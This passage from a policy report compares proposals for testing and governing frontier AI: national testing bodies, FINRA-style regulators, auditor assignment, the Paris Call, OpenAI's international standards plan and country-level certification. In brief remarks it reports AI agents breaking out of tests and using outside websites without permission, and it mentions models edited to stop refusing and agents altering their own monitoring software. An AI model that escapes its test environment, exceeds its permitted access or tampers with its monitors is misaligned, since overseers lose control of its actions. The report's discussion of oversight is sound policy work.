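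Under OpenAI's plan, the centre would recommend a remedy, such as limiting the hacking functions to approved security firms. The developer could still release the model on 1 October, but would have to publish the finding and explain its response. The developer would also risk a lawsuit if somebody used the model to attack a real water company. If the law gave the centre 30 days and it did not finish until 5 October, the model would already be on sale and the developer would face no penalty. The developer would have one commercial reason to wait, because OpenAI also wants to bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models.

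Anthropic's plan has no fixed waiting period, so this model could reach customers before the evaluator had published anything. If the evaluator then concluded that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, the agency could seek a fine or stop the company from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem. In an extreme case, the agency could restrict the model already on sale. Lawmakers might require the agency to go to court first, with temporary measures for imminent danger. Another limit Anthropic suggests would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If the evaluator accepted the developer's safeguards, the agency could then do little unless it could show that the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access.

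During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could ignore the finding. He proposes no duty to publish it, so customers might never hear of it. In the compulsory stage, the model would fail and the developer could not deploy it in the United States, but the rule would not cover other countries. A British water company could face a model that American testers had judged too dangerous for their own market, and British officials would have no right to know why.

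Only the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would reliably hold this model back. That stage would also need an agreed pass mark, which nobody has set. One government might find four successes in ten intolerable, while another might accept that rate if water companies could fix their systems in time.

### What OpenAI's plan needs first

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's text clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Khan argues that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory, because the evaluator can't withhold permission. The deadline weakens it further when the centre is busy. If the centre could test two models a month and received three, the third could go on sale untested. Khan suggests giving the centre enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it falls behind. Liability can't replace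 evaluation when the risk is catastrophic, since a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

Several duties also depend on tests and definitions that don't exist. There is no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI's rules for evaluation and whistleblowers both rely on the term "severe risk", which it does not define. Khan points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. If Congress overrode state laws quickly and the centre took years to build its tests, neither the state laws nor the tests would be in place in the meantime.

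Khan also raises a sensible objection to OpenAI's preference for private assessors. Governments usually certify private firms when there is too much work for officials to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to organise and more independent than firms the developers pay.

OpenAI's choice not to give the centre a veto is defensible. The White House's feud with Anthropic suggests that officials might use a veto against a company they disliked, and an understaffed centre could delay every release. But worry about political control would also lead a foreign government to doubt the centre's advice, even if the centre had no veto.

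### How FINRA works

FINRA writes rules for the firms that buy and sell shares for the public, inspects and investigates them, and can fine or expel them. Most such firms have to belong to it, and their fees pay for much of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. If FINRA fines a broker for selling risky bonds to pensioners without explaining the danger, the broker can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

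The SEC originally had less control. As Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Congress then extended self-regulation to dealers outside the exchanges, whose association was FINRA's predecessor. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve rules, review punishments and impose its own requirements. Frazier thinks some of this increase in power was justified, but that the private regulators gradually became extensions of the government.

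Government supervision alone did not make the dealers' association independent of the dealers. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The association owned and policed the market, and in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to act. The association then separated its regulatory arm from the market and gave people from outside the industry at least half of its board seats.

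These reforms protected investors by making the regulator less independent of the federal government. Americans may well accept that trade-off in stockbroking, where investors mainly fear being cheated by brokers. But a foreign government that relied on a US AI body would want protection from both the AI companies and the White House.

The courts may require even closer federal control. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power over an AI developer. A federal agency would probably have to review any decision to block a model, and the review might take longer than the 30 days before release.

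FINRA also has thousands of members, so few could threaten its budget by leaving. If five AI developers funded the new body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. A developer that could withdraw its share during a dispute would have considerable influence over the testers.

### Money, secrecy and access

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable choice but raise five problems that its design would have to address. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the NSA, the intelligence agency, Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, and Duffy is at the Council on Foreign Relations.

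The first concern is independence. Industry funding has been compared to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change and the board gradually becomes less attentive to the public.

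Secrecy is a harder problem in regulating frontier AI than in regulating stockbroking, because a test of a frontier model may produce information useful for making a weapon. A body with early access to every developer's models would also attract spies. It could become a branch of the intelligence agencies without the usual protections if they controlled it too closely, but it might miss dangers that only secret information would reveal if they stayed away.

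Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would accept an American body funded by industry as a judge of international standards. Access to models is another weakness, since developers now grant it one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. Most of the people who can test these models work for the developers. The science of testing is also immature. Strong models soon score near the top of a benchmark, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model.

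Their main remedy is to separate three jobs. "Specifications" define what counts as safe and what counts as tested. "Infrastructure" is the shared software and equipment for testing. "Evaluation" is running the tests and judging the results. In the water company example, the specification would set how many successful attacks it takes to classify a model as unsafe, the infrastructure would include the simulated pumps, and the evaluator would run the ten attempts. Industry would not fund the specifications. Developers would fund the infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains benchmarks. Organisations with a record of public service would evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

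This would stop a developer from paying for a generous pass mark. Developers would still have some influence, because the test infrastructure can change the score. A simulated network with no alarms is easier to attack than one with alert defenders, so an independent party would have to check the simulation. The specifications would also need funding, and Congress has so far given the US centre very little.

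Some smaller remedies would be easier to adopt. A contract could tie a developer's funding to access over several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The body could also publish a general rating, give the developer a confidential report and keep only the most dangerous details classified. If it agreed on these levels of disclosure before testing began, officials would find it harder to classify an embarrassing result.

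Nguyen and colleagues also propose certifying processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on one day. This makes sense for a product that changes often, but foreign governments would need the scores too.

### Whether seats would win allies' trust

Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start, but they don't say how many or what the members could do. A seat would have some value, because a British or Japanese member could see the test plan, ask why a group of tests had been dropped, and warn colleagues at home.

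Giving allies seats on the body would probably not be enough on its own, mainly because allied members might not see the evidence. The details of a dangerous finding would be in the most secret category, so a member without the right clearance could end up voting on a report they were not allowed to read. American companies would also resist showing their unreleased models to foreign officials.

The board's decisions might not be final. If American courts required a federal agency to review the important ones, that agency could overrule the whole board, including its allied members. The White House could also bypass the body. In September it directly asked companies to withhold models from British testers, and a British seat on a standards board would not have prevented that.

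Regulators in other fields have come to trust their foreign counterparts by seeing evidence and making their own checks. American officials observed the EU's audits of its medicines inspectorates before relying on those inspectorates. European regulators examined and flew the redesigned 737 MAX themselves before accepting it, and they could have refused it. Allied members of an AI body would need comparable rights to be confident in its results, though with those rights they might not need a vote. The rights could include access to test records, permission to repeat a sample of tests, freedom to publish a dissent, and notice before anyone cut them off.

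Which allies had seats would also matter. If only Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU had them, Kenya would still belong to the Network but have no more say over the American tests than before. Countries outside the Network would have even less reason to trust those tests.

### Who chooses the auditor

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh focus on a conflict of interest that the OpenAI and Anthropic plans do not fully remove. A developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, and auditors who want more work have a reason to be lenient. The federation wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, assign them to each job, and collect fees from companies that opt in.

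If one of five accredited auditors rarely found fault, developers choosing for themselves might all hire that one. Random assignment by the clearinghouse would limit that auditor to about a fifth of the work. For high-stakes cases, Anthropic suggests a similar system in which the government would rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The federation proposes this partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and less expert. Private auditors could keep technical judgements further from party politics. But the clearinghouse would still be federal, and officials who controlled accreditation could threaten to remove auditors who displeased them. The opt-in fees are another weakness, because the developer most in need of an audit may not join. Customers, insurers or a later law would have to give developers a reason to join.

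Accreditation might be the most useful part for other governments. Britain could read the accreditation rules and send observers, then decide to rely on any auditor who met those rules without investigating each one separately.

### Objections to licensing and to self-regulation

Two writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object to both of the usual models. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) opposes licensing of the kind the FDA uses for medicines. Londoño expects that companies would capture such a regulator or that politicians would use it against their enemies, and he worries about government power over a product that produces speech.

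But Londoño thinks the White House has created something worse, a "licensing system in disguise". The June executive order says testing is voluntary, but the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce the controls on foreigners living in the United States. OpenAI delayed a model after a reported White House request. No public standard explained what made the models dangerous or what would make them safe. An ordinary licensing law would at least require the government to give reasons and allow appeals, so Londoño wants Congress to write clear rules limited to significant risks.

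His argument also applies to trust from foreign governments. A British official can study a licensing decision that comes with reasons, even if the decision is bad, and decide whether to follow it, but has nothing to examine when the request is informal.

Frazier objects to putting too many powers in one private organisation. A single AI version of FINRA might write standards, accredit auditors, investigate developers and stop releases. The more it could do, the more federal supervision it would need, until it lost the speed that was the reason for making it private. He instead proposes several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks could answer to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biological risks to the health department. The US centre would decide which models to cover and set minimum tests. Federal agencies would make, or promptly review,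 any decision to punish a developer or block a release.

This would be easier to defend in court, and rival testers might improve one another's methods. However, one model can create several kinds of risk. The water company model might pass the biological tests and fail the cyber ones, and no existing department is clearly responsible for loss of control. Frazier admits that developers might look for the most lenient body. Foreign governments would also have to assess several American partners instead of one, although they could begin with the strongest, as the FDA did with European inspectorates.

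### What the government has done

In July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen and colleagues. By early December there was no public sign that the government had created such a body. The administration had instead made a voluntary agreement with the companies.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it provided for internal risk reviews, outside auditors and separate reviews by company boards. He called it "a start".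 The accord resembles the audit part of OpenAI's plan but lacks the compulsory test by a public body. Auditors who report to a company's board may help the company, but a foreign government might never see their findings.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, so he has experience supervising FINRA. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members too. The force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That list doesn't include allied governments. The Justice Department set up another task force in November, but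 its job is to protect American AI from foreign interference and fraud, as Novak reported in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*.

The force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees meet by the January deadline to review compliance. The auditors could start work a month before the companies finish the standards they will be audited against. Each company might also write different standards, which would make the audits hard to compare.

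Congress has considered more formal rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes incident reporting. Khan thought the draft implied spending about $100 million a year on the US centre, while the House bill described earlier would provide $20 million.

The November elections made legislation more likely, but it would still be difficult. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that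 favours stronger AI rules, thinks narrower measures, including whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of incidents to Congress, could win that much support. Compulsory reporting would also help with the planned US-China incident channel.

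## The Paris Call and proposals for international standards

While US policymakers argued over what kind of testing body to build, other governments were making agreements with one another. The earliest committed two institutes to little more than a joint test. By October 2026 Britain and Canada wanted standards to help them recognise good security practices, and in November nine governments and some of the largest AI developers signed a declaration.

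### From joint tests to recognition

The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024. According to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, they planned "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model" and would look into exchanging staff. It was a small promise, and outsiders could check whether the institutes kept it. The pilot test of Meta's Llama model later that year, which Singapore joined, matches the planned exercise.

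AISI's memorandum with Australia's institute, which ministers signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026, went further into methods. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans to develop "international best practice for testing and evaluating AI systems", share research findings and allow staff exchanges. The exchanges could be more useful than the documents, because an Australian engineer who spent six months with AISI's cyber team would learn which results its members argued about and why they chose a particular token limit, details that published reports rarely explain.

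Canada and Korea added standards to the list in July. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said their institutes would support "internationally recognized and interoperable guidelines and standards" for evaluating frontier AI. Two standards are interoperable if people who work under one can use results produced under the other, so they don't have to be identical. For example, Korea might require 20 attempts at each task and Canada 10, as long as the Korean testers recorded every attempt and a Canadian reader could recalculate the score.

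Britain and Canada introduced the idea of recognition in October, when they renewed a partnership from 2024. The government text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer refers to "recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". These practices might include how a company guards its models against theft, but the text does not mention the two governments accepting each other's test results. They also plan to look for areas where they could later work on common international standards, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

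The agreements have become more ambitious but no firmer. In 2024 the two institutes had a specific task, but the British-Canadian text sets no date for recognition and does not list the practices recognition would cover. The two governments could fix this by naming one practice, its standard, and the authority in each country that would check compliance.

Agreements between pairs of countries also multiply quickly. The Network's ten members could form 45 pairs, and a developer might face slightly different terms in each. A single text that many governments sign avoids this problem, but it is useful only if they can agree on enough.

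### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting followed talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

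The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Some reports named fewer governments. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch government did not explain why Sakana AI is missing from its list. Four civil society groups also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The text remained open to new signatories.

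The United States and China, which build most frontier models, did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. Australia, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the European Union did not, although three EU countries signed individually.

Three large American companies made promises to foreign governments that their own government had not endorsed. If the White House again asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers, the Paris Call would give Britain no legal way to object.

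### What binds whom

The Paris Call has no legal force, and some of its promises are much weaker than others. The verbs show the difference.

| Subject | Who makes the promise | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers and developers | "committed to establishing" |
| Publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format | All signatories | "agree to publish" |
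| Meeting safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" |
| Telling others about a model's abilities, limits and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | "support", where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Ways to shut a model down | Developers | "commit to implement" |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" |
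| Laws on who answers for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" |
| Sharing warnings about incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" |

Press accounts made parts of the signed text sound stronger than they are. ABC Color, drawing on a statement from the French presidency, reported that governments had committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm. In the signed text, governments only recognise that the law should clarify this.

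The promise to publish is the most useful one for other countries. Suppose AISI reports that a model took over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and Japan's institute reports 2 of 10 for the same model. An official in Sierra Leone might conclude that one of the teams was incompetent. If both teams filled in the same form, the official could see that AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt and Japan's institute allowed 10 million, which may well explain the gap. A public repository would make both forms available in one place. According to the Dutch government's text, the repository "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests.

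The signatories still have to design the form, which the Network's members also left undecided in February. They would have to decide, too, who judges whether a finding is sensitive. Otherwise, a government embarrassed by a finding, or a developer worried about sales, could keep it out of the repository by calling it a security matter.

The promise on standards is harder to interpret. Signatories are to ensure compliance with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" helps countries with few experts, because it lets an authority adopt a standard written elsewhere. Norway could recognise an ISO standard or a British test method without drafting its own. But authorities in two countries could recognise different standards, and a developer would have to meet both.

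The promise also assumes that a competent authority exists. Britain has no regulator for frontier developers, so companies have little to comply with until Parliament creates one. In Finland, France and the Netherlands, these developers are supervised by the EU's AI Office, which is not a national body. The drafters presumably meant to include it, but the text does not make this clear.

Developers promise to support qualified independent evaluators, but only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic could sign this and still launch its next model as it launched Mythos 5.1, without giving AISI access first. The promise on shutdown is firmer. It covers training and internal use as well as public release, which matters because several of the incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing models. It applies only to systems within the developer's control,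 so it does not cover copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledge a related risk, "abliteration", in which someone edits a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but they do not promise a remedy.

The third part of the declaration, on incidents, begins with a commitment to early warning systems, but the details are much more cautious. Signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among governments and companies. They will also explore whether a new mechanism would help. The term "AI control incidents" resembles the American agencies' "control incident", but the Paris Call does not define it and sets no deadline for sending a warning.

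### Starting with a voluntary text

Critics objected mainly to the lack of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." According to Stanciuc, the French group CeSIA also said that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc's article added that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* doubted how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China.

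These objections are strongest where a company would lose something by keeping its promise. A developer about to release a profitable model has a reason to decide that outside evaluation is not "appropriate", and no signatory can overrule that decision under the Paris Call.

But a binding text would probably have had fewer signatures. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, Libnanews reported. Japan might well have refused to sign a treaty with common penalties, which would also have taken years to negotiate and ratify.

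Voluntary promises can also become law later. The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit included the four duties that CSIS found in every framework it compared. Two of those frameworks, California's law and the EU code, came afterwards. The promises may not have led to the rules, since companies may have promised what they expected governments to require. Either way, lawmakers did not have to persuade developers that a safety framework was possible, because the developers had already agreed to write one.

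The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since the declaration itself cites the Seoul commitments. But in Paris, heads of government and chief executives signed the same text, so each side can point to what the other promised.

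The publication pledge is the most likely to work without enforcement. AISI and Japan's institute belong to governments that signed it and can tell them to publish in the agreed form. Britain has a forum for the next step in the G20 group of large economies, which includes both the United States and China. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to advance international standards.

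### OpenAI's plan for compatible standards

On 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, OpenAI published a more detailed plan in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Two days later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council. The company calls for national and international standards that complement each other, with the United States leading the work.

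InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) lists three difficulties that OpenAI wants to address. National rules on evaluation and reporting are diverging. Countries struggle to manage shared risks alone. The expertise needed to develop frontier models is also unevenly spread, so many governments cannot judge these risks for themselves.

OpenAI proposes building on existing institutes instead of creating a new organisation. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named institutes in ten countries, including Germany and India, which do not belong to the Network. Standards work would run through the US centre, then called CAISI, and national industry bodies. They would consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics.

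The standards would cover three subjects. The first is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company. The second is human oversight of that research, especially which events should trigger an immediate human review. For example, a standard might require a review whenever an agent tries to change the software that monitors it. The third is incident reporting, with common levels of severity. If a level 4 incident meant the same in Seoul as in Washington, officials could compare reports without first having to agree on definitions.

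The standards would not automatically restrict a release. They "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to make them law. OpenAI compares this with aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. But aviation authorities must also recognise foreign licences that meet the minimum standards. Published accounts of OpenAI's plan include no comparable requirement, so a country could sign up to the standards and still ignore other countries' tests.

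### The company's interest

OpenAI would benefit from its own plan. Common standards would cut its compliance costs, and it would avoid oversight by an international body that could delay a release. Few people outside the frontier companies know how to measure automated AI research, so OpenAI's staff would probably have a large part in writing the tests. The company is already well placed to do so. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists OpenAI's membership of the ISO and IEC committee on AI and of NIST's AI consortium, and its role in founding an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

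OpenAI's timing may matter too. When it called for binding American rules on 9 September, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and facing questions about its agents, which had broken out of tests and used outside websites without permission, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Investors tend to prefer predictable rules, and support for standards may reassure politicians after a bad summer. OpenAI is fairly open about its commercial motive. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, describes strong safeguards as "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption".

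OpenAI's proposal could be good even though the company has an interest in it, and parts of it would put the company at a disadvantage. A common measure of automated research would reveal to rivals how far OpenAI had got in automating its own. Shared severity levels would make its incidents easy to compare with theirs. Lehane also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, which a company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to propose.

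Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI had asked for compulsory American rules that include evaluation before deployment. But internationally, the company wants voluntary standards. If Congress passed the American rules and most other governments adopted only the voluntary standards, the main compulsory test before release would take place in the United States. Other countries would depend on the US centre to run it well and tell them the result.

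American leadership is the weakest part of OpenAI's plan for global standards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* reported OpenAI's argument that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because its companies are at the front of the field and it is at the centre of finance, trade and defence networks. Both reasons concern influence, but good standards also need a competent body to draft them and a government that explains its decisions. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June by a former White House staff member who had contributed to the administration's AI strategy, said that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a new model cleared for release, "the administration itself" included. It added that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. Allies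 may accept American leadership anyway because the models are American, but they would have better reason to do so if CAISI published its work again.

### Certifying whole countries

OpenAI would leave each government to decide whether it enforces anything. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to pressure governments that don't. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled partly on ICAO's audits, to certify countries rather than companies or their AI models. The IAIO would check whether a country's laws met minimum standards for frontier AI and whether its regulator could enforce them in practice. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

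In a hypothetical case, Country A builds frontier models, Country B makes AI chips and has a large market for software, and Country C has one frontier developer and many companies that sell accounting and translation software built on that developer's model. The minimum standards require each country to license frontier developers, have their models tested before release and employ enough inspectors to check compliance. A and B meet the standards. C has a suitable law but only two inspectors, neither of whom has visited the developer, so the IAIO refuses to certify it.

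A and B then ban C's software, and B stops selling chips to C. The ban costs C's software companies $7 billion of the $10 billion a year they earned abroad, which gives them a strong reason to press their government to hire inspectors. Once the IAIO sees evidence of real inspections, it can certify C, and trade resumes.

The weak point is B, whose hospitals like C's cheap software. If members may choose whether to enforce the ban, B can keep buying from C, and A's restrictions hurt C much less. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. B would then lose its own certificate, and access to A's market, if it kept trading with C. International agreements are often weak because somebody has to organise punishment when a country breaks the rules. Under this design the punishment happens by default, and B would have to persuade other members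 to change the rules to avoid it. Some international shipping rules already work this way.

Enforcement would be harder for software than for ships. A company in B could download C's model, adapt it and sell the result to A inside a scheduling program without customs officers seeing anything unusual. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls would have to develop further.

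The proposal would also help countries with advanced companies protect industrial secrets from foreign inspectors, because national regulators would deal with the developers and the international body would examine the regulators. Countries that could not afford their own regulator might ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

### A powerful country that stays out

The example changes if A refuses to join. Suppose A's models provide 80% of the advanced AI used in B and C, and A's companies earn 20% of their revenue there. B and C could certify each other and ban A's products. Their banks and hospitals would immediately lose their best tools, and A's companies would lose that revenue. B could also withhold its chips, its strongest form of pressure, but it would lose its biggest customer.

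B and C would therefore be tempted to exempt A or certify it leniently. Every other country would then see that the rules apply only to the weak. Trager and colleagues recognise a similar danger when members leave. If a key state withdrew from the stricter version of the agreement, others might follow until only the weaker version was left, or no agreement at all.

The United States is in much the same position as A. It can rate foreign aviation authorities because foreign airlines want to fly there, but under this proposal other countries would judge American oversight of products they badly want to buy. President Trump has rejected worldwide AI regulation, so his administration is unlikely to accept their judgement. If China also stayed out, it could trade with the countries in its own AI partnerships.

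A powerful country's companies might still want it to join. Losing a fifth of their sales would matter to developers about to list on the stock market, and they would be more likely to press their government to join if the European Union took part, because its market is so large. However, a careful developer in A could not exempt itself, since the IAIO certifies countries rather than companies. The IAIO could inspect such a company directly and let it keep exporting, which would be fairer to the company but would remove much of the pressure on A's government to join.

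Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might start and admit others later. In 2023, they expected countries to introduce licensing and liability rules for AI within a few years. By December 2026 the EU had compulsory rules for frontier developers, but the United States had no federal law of this kind and Australia had only announced a regulator. Britain would also fail to meet the standards if they required an authority with powers over developers, however good AISI's tests were.

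### What a national institute would give up

All these plans leave testing to national institutes, but they ask for different sacrifices in return.

| Plan | What the institute or its government would give up | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada partnership | In time, its own check of security practices that it recognises | Its own tests and all decisions about models |
| Paris Call | Its own report format, and the option of keeping non-sensitive findings private | The choice of which standards to recognise |
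| OpenAI's plan | Its own benchmarks and incident categories, where common ones replace them | The decision on whether to make the standards law |
| Jurisdictional certification | Freedom from outside audit, the right to set weaker rules, and trade with uncertified countries | Direct dealings with developers |

Each plan would be harder for some institutes to follow than for others. AISI already publishes detailed results, so under the Paris Call it would have to do little more than adopt a new form. The US centre could not have kept the promise to publish, because it has been under orders since June to keep its assessments private.

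OpenAI's plan would require the least change from the United States, because American experts would lead the drafting and the common benchmarks would probably look much like the ones they already use. Korea's institute might have to drop tests it had designed around Korean language and law, or run them in addition to the common set. Kenya's institute has few tests of its own to lose, but it would have little influence over the common set unless the plan also paid for Kenyan staff to help draft it.

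Certification requires more than either, and most of it would have to come from governments rather than institutes. The IAIO could find AISI's testers excellent and still refuse to certify Britain because nobody there could act on their findings. AISI might welcome a refusal, since it would give ministers a commercial reason to create the regulator that the Commons committee has asked for.

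## How frontier AI differs from other regulated sectors

Hassabis's standards body, OpenAI's comparison with aviation and the plan to certify whole countries all borrow from older sectors. The rules will work only if frontier AI resembles stockbroking, aircraft or shipping in the ways those rules depend on. The usual doubts are about what testers can measure, how fast models change, and who gets to see them.

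### What a test score means

Aviation authorities can compare a predicted failure rate with decades of accident records, but nothing comparable connects a frontier model's test score with harm. The best-known attempt to give scores a meaning outside the test comes from METR, an evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley, California. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes people. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve gives 80% for half-hour tasks, 50% for two-hour tasks and 20% for eight-hour tasks, the horizon is two hours.

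*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed this measure because "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". The measure has not solved that problem, because METR's tasks, unlike most real work, are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

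*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark scores with records from inside AI companies. It reports that models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an experienced employee might do the same job up to ten times faster. The projections are also based on a general index of model ability rather than direct tests. Even so, the gap is too wide for a regulator to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how a model performs at work.

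The scores can also understate the danger. An agent that fails 99 times in 100 is useless for ordinary work, but a criminal who runs it against 500 companies can expect to break into five.

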